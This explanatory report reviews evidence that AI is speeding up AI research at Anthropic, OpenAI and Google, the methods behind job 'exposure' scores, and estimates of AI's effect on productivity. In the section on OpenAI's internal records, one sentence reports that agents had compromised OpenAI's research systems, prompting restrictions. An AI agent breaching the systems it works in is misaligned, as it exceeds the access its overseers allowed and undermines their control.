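Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR assessed Anthropic's research as a whole. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

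The public part of the evidence is mostly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate, a twofold speed-up with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to other work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly, without mentioning the limit to well-specified tasks.

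METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

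Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster only in late 2025 because the company got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. This rival explanation fits the public data well. After the assessment appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have been the cause. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as one would expect if part of it came from Anthropic catching up. METR suggests other reasons for the difference, such as Anthropic's earlier scores having been too low.

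If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising, whereas a new training method could raise it once and leave it there, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the evidence that might settle it is in the redacted part of METR's report.

If METR is right about AI's role, researchers must be getting far more help than any trial has measured. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, and training compute hasn't started growing faster, so software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding improvements, labour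 has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that labour is now sped up about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

The uplift in labour speed needed to double the pace of research depends heavily on the formula. Kwa cites one from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour speed to the power of 0.55, so an uplift of only 3.5 times is enough. The table shows how far apart the estimates are.

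| Whose uplift | Period | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers | Early 2025 | METR's first trial | 0.84x |
| Open-source developers | Late 2025 | METR's second trial | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Technical workers | Early 2026 | Their own estimate of value | 1.4x to 2x |
| Technical workers | Early 2026 | Their own estimate of speed | 3x |
| Anthropic's staff | March 2026 | Their own estimate | 4x |
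| Anthropic's researchers | Spring 2026 | Kwa's calculation from code output | About 2.5x |
| Anthropic's researchers | Autumn 2026 | Cotra's calculation from the pace of progress | About 10x |

Some of the rise must be real, since the models improved greatly between the first row and the last. But only the first two rows come from experiments, and the largest figure assumes that AI caused the acceleration, which is disputed. If the true uplift in autumn was threefold, then by Cotra's reasoning software would improve about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of 3). Overall progress would be 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, which is still within METR's range. The public evidence supports a substantial effect of AI on Anthropic's research, but it doesn't establish a tenfold uplift.

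The size of the effect matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold but posed a low risk of catastrophe.

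### Records of work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had stepped in at least once.

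The same document announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It could do them "under human direction", and the record of interventions suggests that it relied heavily on that direction.

In November OpenAI published a second instalment, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents were now completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Results varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of the checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

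Naam concluded from these data, and from similar figures in the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that horizons based on METR's chart were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam got these ratios by estimating each model's 80% horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and comparing it with the horizon in the company's records. When Naam used the best model available on 1 September instead of matching the models, the expected horizon was 26.7 hours, and the ratios were 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Those ratios imply horizons at work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

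One of the three objections Naam answers is that the index may be the wrong starting point, which is a serious problem for the larger ratios. METR's November figure of 27 hours at 50% success implies a horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% success, far below Naam's 26.7 hours. This lower range is 22 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so METR's measurement roughly supports the ratio of 33. The conversion from the index probably accounts for much of the ratio of 133.

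Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison, but this too would affect only the larger ratios, because the smaller ones compare models from the same company. There is also little sign of a lead big enough to close a 33-fold gap. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same, and Fable 5.2 scored roughly twice as high.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging to Naam's figure. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done or that nobody has explained properly. Human researchers would fail at these requests too. If they make up 15% of all requests, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a typical slope for METR's curve (0.6 for each doubling of task length), this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, even if the agent handles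 the other requests as well as it handles METR's tasks. If they make up 20%, no agent can reach 80% on tasks of any length.

At 50% success, the same 15% would shorten the horizon only by a factor of 1.5, so comparing 50% horizons is fairer. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon at around two or three hours, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the models may differ and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates. The gap is still about tenfold, which impossible tasks alone are unlikely to explain. The messiness and missing context that Ho described in 2025 probably explain much of the rest.

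Whether the gap is growing matters even more to a forecaster. In a comment on Ho's essay, Thomas Kwa predicted that more realistic tests would be harder for AI by a constant factor but that scores on them would improve at a similar rate. Naam thinks this is wrong, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI reports that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If they keep moving to harder tasks of the same length, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI also restricted its research systems in July after agents had compromised them, which may have made some work harder.

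The Remote Labor Index doesn't have this problem, because its researchers don't choose new tasks as agents improve, as OpenAI's staff do. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the odds of success on the index rose 27-fold, from about 1:39 to 0.7:1. On a typical METR task, doubling the horizon every 3.6 months would raise the odds of success about eightfold in that time. The two scales may not match exactly, but performance on these realistic projects clearly didn't lag behind METR's trend. This favours Kwa's prediction, at least for work that a client can describe in advance.

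If the gap stays at tenfold, models will reach a given time horizon on real work 3.3 doublings later than on METR's tasks. That is a delay of 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 23 months if it doubles every seven. With Naam's 33-fold gap, the delay would be 18 or 35 months. If the gap is widening, the delay will be longer, and nobody can calculate it from METR's chart alone.

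## Scoring jobs by their exposure to AI

METR's time horizons mostly concern software, and the Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects. Economists want to know about every occupation, but testing AI on that much work would be expensive. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers only 44 occupations, and *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GDPval's test questions cost more than $500,000 to produce. Exposure scores are a cheap substitute. A person or an AI model reads a description of each task in a job and judges, without observing AI do the task, whether AI could do it or greatly speed it up.

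In the best-known early estimate, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University concluded in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier on those labels to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

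Thirteen years later, nothing close to that has happened. US unemployment is about 4%, according to Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). The paper also cites a prominent estimate that a quarter of US jobs could move abroad. A decade after that estimate, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. Frey and Osborne could fairly reply that they estimated what computers would be able to do, not how many jobs employers would automate. But many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and that forecast was badly wrong.

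### Labelling a job's tasks

Most later researchers have scored tasks instead of whole jobs, since a technology can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. They get the tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations. The tasks it lists for online merchants include confirming completed orders by email.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, labelled 19,265 of these tasks. A task has direct exposure (E1) if a language model alone could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. It has exposure with added software (E2) if the model alone couldn't do this but software built on top of it could. All other tasks have no exposure (E0). They scored each occupation by adding up its exposed tasks, giving O\*NET's "core" tasks twice the weight of the rest.

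Suppose a job has 20 equally important tasks, of which four are directly exposed and eight are exposed with added software. The score depends on how much credit the eight receive:

- With no credit, it is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%.
- With half credit, it is (4 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 20, or 40%.
- With full credit, it is (4 + 8) ÷ 20, or 60%.

Eloundou and colleagues calculated all three versions and mainly used the middle one, because building the extra software takes further investment. Their best-known result, which uses that version, is that 80% of US workers have jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have jobs with at least half exposed. The 19% falls to 3% if tasks that need added software are not counted as exposed, and rises to 49% if they are fully counted.

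*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) tested this choice on two sets of labels. GPT-4 produced the first set for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. Seven AI models produced the second set for the 2026 paper, using news reports, research abstracts and facts about working conditions along with each task. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above 50%.

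| Credit for tasks that need added software | 2023 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| A quarter | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the 2023 labels, this choice alone can raise the number of exposed workers 13-fold, without any change in what anyone thinks AI can do. It also determines whether exposure seems to have grown. Since 2023, the number of exposed workers has more than doubled according to the first row, but fallen by a third according to the last.

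The 2023 labels put 41% of tasks in the added-software group, while the seven newer models put between 12% and 24% there. Six of the seven also found more direct exposure than GPT-4 had. The results differ partly because AI has improved. The original definition of direct exposure assumed a model that could read at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. The 2026 version assumes an agent that can browse the web and work in office software. But the newer models were also less likely to count software that nobody has built. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much such software should count, so anyone who publishes a score should show the alternatives.

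### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, tried to measure how much of this potential people are using. Their "observed exposure" combines the 2023 labels with records of work-related use of Claude from August and November 2025. The records include conversations in the Claude app and requests that other software sends to the model. For each task, the formula is

task score = U × F × A

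U is 1 if the task appears at least 100 times in the records and 0 if it doesn't. F is 1 if the task has any exposure under Eloundou and colleagues' labels and 0 if it has none. A ranges from 0.5, if people use Claude only to assist them with the task, to 1, if they have it do the whole task. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the estimated time workers spend on each.

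In the 20-task job, 12 tasks have some exposure. Suppose five of them appear in the records often enough to count, and Claude does two by itself and assists with three. If all 20 tasks take equally long, observed exposure is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 20, or 17.5%.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that AI could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but the observed exposure of these occupations was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, were in occupations with zero observed exposure.

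The difference between 94% and 33% probably overstates the gap between possible and actual use. If people used Claude for every feasible task but always as an assistant, the formula would give only 47%. The measure also leaves out ChatGPT, Gemini and specialised products such as legal tools. And because the threshold of 100 uses is the same for every task, a task that few people do may miss it even if most of them use Claude. Observed exposure is therefore best read as a lower bound on use. It may still overstate how much useful work AI does, since people can try Claude on a task and throw away the result. Anthropic has also calculated job scores that account for how often Claude succeeds.

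Some of the gap is real, and Wan and colleagues used a simulation to look for its causes. An AI model simulates a worker, divides a task into steps, and estimates how long each step takes with and without a chatbot. In the simulation, the chatbot saved at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations, compared with 68.7% under the usual method of labelling whole tasks. For example, the usual method predicted a time saving of 80% to 100% for taking restaurant reservations, while the simulation predicted at most 25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can do little.

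Even among the tasks where the simulation predicted a saving of a quarter or more, 79% had little or no recorded Claude use. Where it predicted smaller savings, the most common obstacle was physical work, but privacy rules and companies' closed computer systems also mattered. The predicted savings and obstacles are an AI model's guesses about work it has never done. The simulation covers only chatbots, so it probably underestimates what agents that can operate other software could save by late 2026.

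### Who does the rating

Eloundou and colleagues rated some activities themselves and gave the rest to people who had reviewed AI output for OpenAI. These raters knew the technology but not most of the jobs. They mainly labelled general activities, usually without knowing the occupation. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to casino cashiers, who handle cash in person, and to online merchants, who need only a computer.

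The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. They would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave this label to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their labels was just 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when tasks that AI could help with only through added software also counted as fully exposed, so they agreed much more on whether AI could help at all than on whether it could already help without that software.

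Asking the workers themselves avoids one of these problems. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from the International Labour Organization, which had 1,640 workers rate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts then reviewed the ratings, because people who know a job well may not know what AI can do.

AI models are much cheaper raters, but their labels can be unstable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (May 2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi asked models to label tasks without any supporting evidence. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels. When the models first read relevant news and research, fewer than 1.6% changed.

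Stable labels can still be wrong, so the researchers also took 200 cases where the label made with evidence differed from the one made without it. Five people, all authors or members of the research group, judged which label was better without knowing which was based on evidence. The majority preferred the label based on evidence in 70% of cases and the other in 24%, though the judges often disagreed with each other. This gives some support for using evidence, but judgements from people who do the jobs would be more convincing.

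The choice of model can matter even more. Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, as reported in *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), however, three other models rated 17,951 tasks using different instructions, and their averages were closer: 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6 out of 100. These instructions had the models screen out physical tasks first, which may have made their scores more similar.

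The same paper shows why different exposure scores can look more consistent than they are. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores, but only 0.38 to 0.43 without the physical tasks. Correlations usually fall when the range of tasks is narrower, but this is a large drop. Both methods give low scores to physical tasks such as repairing a roof. Their scores agree much less on which desk work a language model can do, which is what most users of the scores want to know.

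### How long each task takes

If AI can help with four of a job's ten tasks, the job is 40% exposed by task count, but those four tasks might take up only 5% of the working day. O\*NET surveys workers about how often they do each task, but not about how long it takes. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight, but this does little to account for time. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a task is core explains only 1.3% of the variation in the paper's time estimates.

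To make those estimates, they had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of tasks and choose which takes longer to do once. They turned the answers into a ranking for each occupation. A computer program then looked for durations that fitted the ranking and, multiplied by how often workers do each task, added up to a seven-hour day. The results change some scores enormously:

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of working time |
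|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Economists | 44% | 88% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists have several tasks that are exposed to AI, such as keeping treatment records, but they spend most of their time giving massages. Actuaries spend most of their time on calculation and analysis, which are exposed, although many of their other tasks, such as testifying before public agencies, are not.

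Weighting by time replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs, while actuaries, economists and statisticians were among those that entered. Clerical and customer service jobs can still be highly exposed. Customer service representatives have 78% of their time exposed, and four of the occupations that dropped out, including bookkeeping clerks, scored higher than before but were overtaken by occupations whose scores rose more.

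The time estimates are uncertain too. For 64% of occupations, no set of durations fitted the whole ranking, so the researchers dropped part of it. They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks. The estimates matched each group's combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's own ranking did. This agreement supports the order of the tasks but not the hours, which nobody has measured. The figures of 16% and 89% are good reasons to distrust a simple count of tasks, but they are too rough to treat as precise.

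### Why exposure is not job loss

Even a perfectly measured score would not show how many jobs AI will eliminate. A task counts as exposed if AI can only halve the time it takes. In the 20-task job with a score of 60%, halving the time for all 12 exposed tasks saves 30% of the working week. The employer could then cut staff, produce more or let people spend longer on the other eight tasks. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

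The scores also treat each task as if it were independent of the others. Suppose architects spend half their time on drawings and half on site visits, and every building needs both. If AI did all the drawings instantly, the architects could finish at most twice as many buildings. They would still have to make the site visits, which might become more valuable. Another job could have the same average score of 50% even though its exposed tasks follow one another, so that AI could take over a whole stage of the work and one person could supervise many such stages. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if work doesn't divide into separate tasks, their analysis would "largely be invalidated".

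Lund and colleagues cite a comparison of exposure scores from the past decade, including Frey and Osborne's, which found that no single score predicted the risk of unemployment well. Observed exposure is weakly related to official job forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034 for every ten additional points of observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory take this as partial support for their measure, and found no such relationship for the 2023 scores alone. But the relationship only shows that two forecasts agree slightly, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that the government's past projections added little to simply extrapolating trends.

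### Which scores predict actual use

Exposure scores have done better at predicting where people use AI. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues compared several of them with Claude's usage records. They paired tasks that had recorded use with tasks that had none, and measured how often the task with recorded use had the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They did this for all tasks, and then for only those classified as exposed under the 2023 labels. They also calculated each score's correlation with observed exposure across occupations.

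| Score | Right order, all tasks | Right order, exposed tasks only | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 labels | 77% | 54% | 0.64 |
| Seven newer models, no evidence | 81% | 65% | 0.60 |
| Same, fitted to Claude use | 82% | 67% | 0.64 |
| Seven newer models with evidence | 80% | 64% | 0.66 |
| Same, fitted to Claude use | 79% | 64% | 0.69 |

The best score for ranking tasks was an average across seven models that were given no news or research to read, weighted to fit past Claude use. For ranking occupations, the best score came from models that did read this evidence, with the same kind of fitting, but it was only slightly better than the 2023 labels. The evidence didn't help the models rank tasks and mainly lowered their scores, from an average of 0.47 to 0.31 before fitting.

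The comparison in the first column is not entirely fair. It favours the 2023 labels because observed exposure is zero by definition for any task they rule out, but it also puts them at a disadvantage because they have only three possible values and so produce many ties. When the researchers rounded the newer scores to three values as well, the newer scores lost their lead in the first column. Their lead in the second column shrank but remained, and it is the most useful result. Among tasks that AI might be able to speed up, the 2023 labels are little better than chance at predicting which ones people use Claude for. They do better by volume, since tasks labelled directly exposed account for 68% of Claude use, presumably because a few of those tasks are very common.

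All these tests use records from one company, whose customers include many programmers. Surveys of workers provide a check that doesn't depend on Claude. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that exposure strongly predicts whether European workers use generative AI, although some workers in the least exposed occupations also use it.

Exposure also predicts how much AI use differs between countries. Murugan and colleagues calculated average exposure for 141 countries and found that a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. Scores from Microsoft and OpenAI's usage data showed the same pattern. But the share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation in national exposure, so that share alone would probably have predicted AI use almost as well. Countries with more white-collar workers also tend to be richer, so their people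 can more easily afford computers and AI subscriptions.

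## Estimating effects on the whole economy

An exposure score shows how much of a job AI might speed up. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, economists also need to know how much of that work companies will find worth giving to AI, and how much they will save. Estimates vary widely. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a summary of a talk by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, contrasts two of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projects economic growth of 10% to 20% a year, while the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.5% in total over a decade.

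### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu first published the estimate in 2024, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The method relies on Hulten's theorem. If an activity makes up 5% of the economy and its costs fall by 10%, productivity in the whole economy rises by 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. For AI, this becomes

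productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace where Acemoglu's inputs came from. The exposed share is 19.9% of GDP, based on Eloundou and colleagues' labels. The share worth automating is 23%, from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of using AI with the cost of paying people. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one in which AI raised customer service workers' productivity by 14% and another in which it raised analysts' by 40%. That gives 27%, but it applies only to labour, which accounts for 57% of the cost of exposed work. The average task therefore becomes about 15% cheaper, and the whole calculation is

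0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7% over ten years

The journal version gives a maximum of 0.66%, which corresponds to a cost saving of 14% if the first two inputs are unchanged. Acemoglu also estimated a lower figure of 0.55%, because the experiments tested tasks that are fairly easy for AI and savings on harder work will probably be smaller. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still gave that figure in June.

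Spread over ten years, the 0.7% estimate is 0.07 percentage points a year. Haskel and Corrado list it as 0.12 points a year because they compare forecasts of labour productivity (output per hour of work), which rises by more than TFP. The highest forecast on their list is 3.5 points.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the result. Acemoglu's inputs are roughly 20%, 23% and 14%, and their product is 0.64%. Doubling all three gives 5.2%, eight times as much.

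### The same formula with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence, and their central estimate is almost ten times Acemoglu's.

| Estimate | Exposed | Worth automating | Labour saving | Labour's share of costs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, lowest | 18.5% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
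| Aghion and Bunel, central | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 12.4% |

Their best argument is that Acemoglu's use of the 23% figure assumes AI will be no cheaper in ten years than it was when the study was done. If computing costs kept falling by 22% a year, about half of the vision tasks would become worth automating within a decade, and if costs halved every year, about 80% would. Computer vision is also a poor guide to language models, which cost different amounts and do different work.

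Raising the exposed share from 19.9% to 60% triples the result, more than any other change, but the evidence for the higher figure is weaker. It comes from a study that scored the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. It is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. With Acemoglu's 19.9% and their other inputs, the result is 2.3% over ten years.

The estimate of labour savings is also out of date, since the experiments tested tools from 2023 or earlier. But newer evidence doesn't clearly support a much higher estimate. METR's second trial with programmers measured time savings of 4% to 18%, which probably understates the real savings. The gains in value that technical workers reported to METR are equivalent to savings of 29% to 50%. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026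 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than expected, but maintained that companies were still slow to use them in production.

Two later estimates are higher still. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets about 20% over ten years by assuming that AI raises productivity on exposed tasks by an average of 175%. The formula gives that result if 19.9% of tasks are exposed, labour's share is 57%, and every exposed task is worth automating. If only 23% of exposed tasks were worth automating, as Acemoglu assumes, the result would be 4.6%. The formula also requires a percentage cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, so the 175% productivity gain can't be used directly. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%, which would reduce the 20% estimate to about 7%.

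Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude conversations would have taken without AI. Claude put the average time saving at 80%. Anthropic applied the estimated savings to every worker who does those tasks, assumed no savings on other tasks, and calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, or 1.1 points to total factor productivity growth. This assumes that everyone adopts AI within ten years and that AI does not improve.

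Much of the difference from Acemoglu's result comes from how Anthropic measures the saving on each task. It uses the logarithm of the speed-up, so a task that takes a fifth as long counts as a gain of 161% (the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61). This measure is correct if the task's share of total spending stays the same as the task gets cheaper, but too high if that share shrinks.

The 80% saving is also doubtful. Claude couldn't see how long people spent checking and correcting its work, and randomised trials have usually found smaller savings. When Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks, they correlated at 0.44 with the actual times, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is better evidence that Claude can rank tasks by length than that it can estimate the size of the saving. Anthropic later accounted for how often Claude fails, which roughly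 halved the 1.8 points, according to The Decoder. On requests sent by other software, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks of under an hour and 45% of tasks of over five hours.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect without task data, by comparing it with earlier technologies. Electricity raised annual productivity growth in Europe from 1.8% to 3.1% in the 1920s, and computers raised it in the United States from 1.4% to 2.2% around 2000. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. This method avoids the doubtful inputs, but it assumes that AI's effect will be similar, which people disagree about.

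An increase of this size would matter but would not transform the economy. Economic Innovation Group (2026) calculates that raising US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year would leave GDP per person 7% higher after a decade. Productivity grew by nearly 3% a year during the 1995 to 2004 boom. In its August analysis, the group considers it plausible that AI is contributing to the recent acceleration in US productivity, but leaves open whether AI started it.

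### Estimates from public institutions

Estimates by researchers at central banks and international organisations mostly fall between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's. A table on the website tecunningham (2025) lists an OECD estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year and a European Central Bank estimate of 0.29. Both come from research papers and are not official growth forecasts.

The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth* starts from Acemoglu's formula but adds adoption as an input, so a task contributes only to the extent that firms are expected to use AI for it. It also calculates the gains industry by industry. Its abstract, as quoted in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か* (2025), estimates that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, with very little in manual industries such as farming and fishing. Separating the industries matters because spending shifts between them. If AI halves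 the price of accountancy and people don't buy twice as much, accountancy becomes a smaller part of the economy. Further improvements in it then add less to overall growth, which depends more on slow-improving industries such as construction. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university group that analyses US fiscal policy, also uses Acemoglu's framework. Its paper *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Mouchel and colleagues showed that the number of jobs above such a threshold depends heavily on the labelling rules. According to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), the group projects a total gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055. The gain by 2035 is about twice Acemoglu's figure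 for the first decade, and the projected gains over the following two decades are smaller per decade.

### What the formula leaves out

All of these estimates treat AI as a cheaper way to do existing work. If models improve during the decade, more tasks become exposed to AI and the savings on each grow, so a calculation based on today's models is too low. Such a calculation also leaves out products and occupations that don't exist yet. But Acemoglu's version assumes that within ten years companies automate every task worth automating, and they may take longer.

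The largest omission is AI's effect on research. Cheaper production raises growth only until every firm has adopted the technology, whereas cheaper research could raise it for as long as it keeps producing new ideas. Aghion and Bunel leave this effect out because they see no good way to measure it. Tasks that AI hasn't automated may also slow research. If an AI suggests millions of new materials, for example, scientists still have to make and test them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads through research tasks quickly enough.

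The formula also assumes there is enough demand. It calculates how much more the economy could produce if people who lose work find other jobs and someone buys the extra output.

### How GATE produces explosive growth

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, includes some of what the formula omits. It has three linked parts. In the first, spending on chips and on hardware and software research increases effective compute. In the second, more effective compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" to do them. In the third, digital workers, people and machines produce the world's output, some of which pays for more chips and research.

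This can produce very fast growth because it removes a limit on ordinary investment. A country can build more factories, but each new one adds less if the number of workers doesn't grow. In GATE, investment also adds AI workers. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that with GATE's default settings, world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks.

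Aghion and Bunel's central estimate also has AI affecting 30% of tasks (60% × 50%), but it adds only 0.68 percentage points to annual growth. This is because their AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 40%, while AI in GATE does the tasks entirely, with as many digital workers as the chips allow. People in GATE can then move to the remaining 70% of tasks. How much this raises output depends on how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, which GATE represents with a parameter ρ. The lower ρ is, the more the scarce tasks limit total output.

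With a standard production function, and unlimited digital workers for a fraction f of tasks, the economy's effective supply of labour is multiplied by

(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) if displaced people move to other tasks, or (1 − f)^(1/ρ) if they stop working

For f = 30%, this gives:

| How strongly tasks hold each other back | People move to other tasks | People stop working |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's default (ρ = −0.65) | 2.5x | 1.7x |
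| More strongly (ρ = −2) | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| Completely, with tasks needed in fixed proportions | 1.4x | 1.0x |

If labour accounts for 60% of output, multiplying the amount of labour by 2.5 raises output by about 70% even without new machines. Spread over three years, that is growth of 20% a year. The table also shows that stricter bottlenecks alone don't prevent a boom in the model, because moving everyone to the remaining tasks increases output even when tasks are needed in fixed proportions. The gain disappears only if displaced people also stop working.

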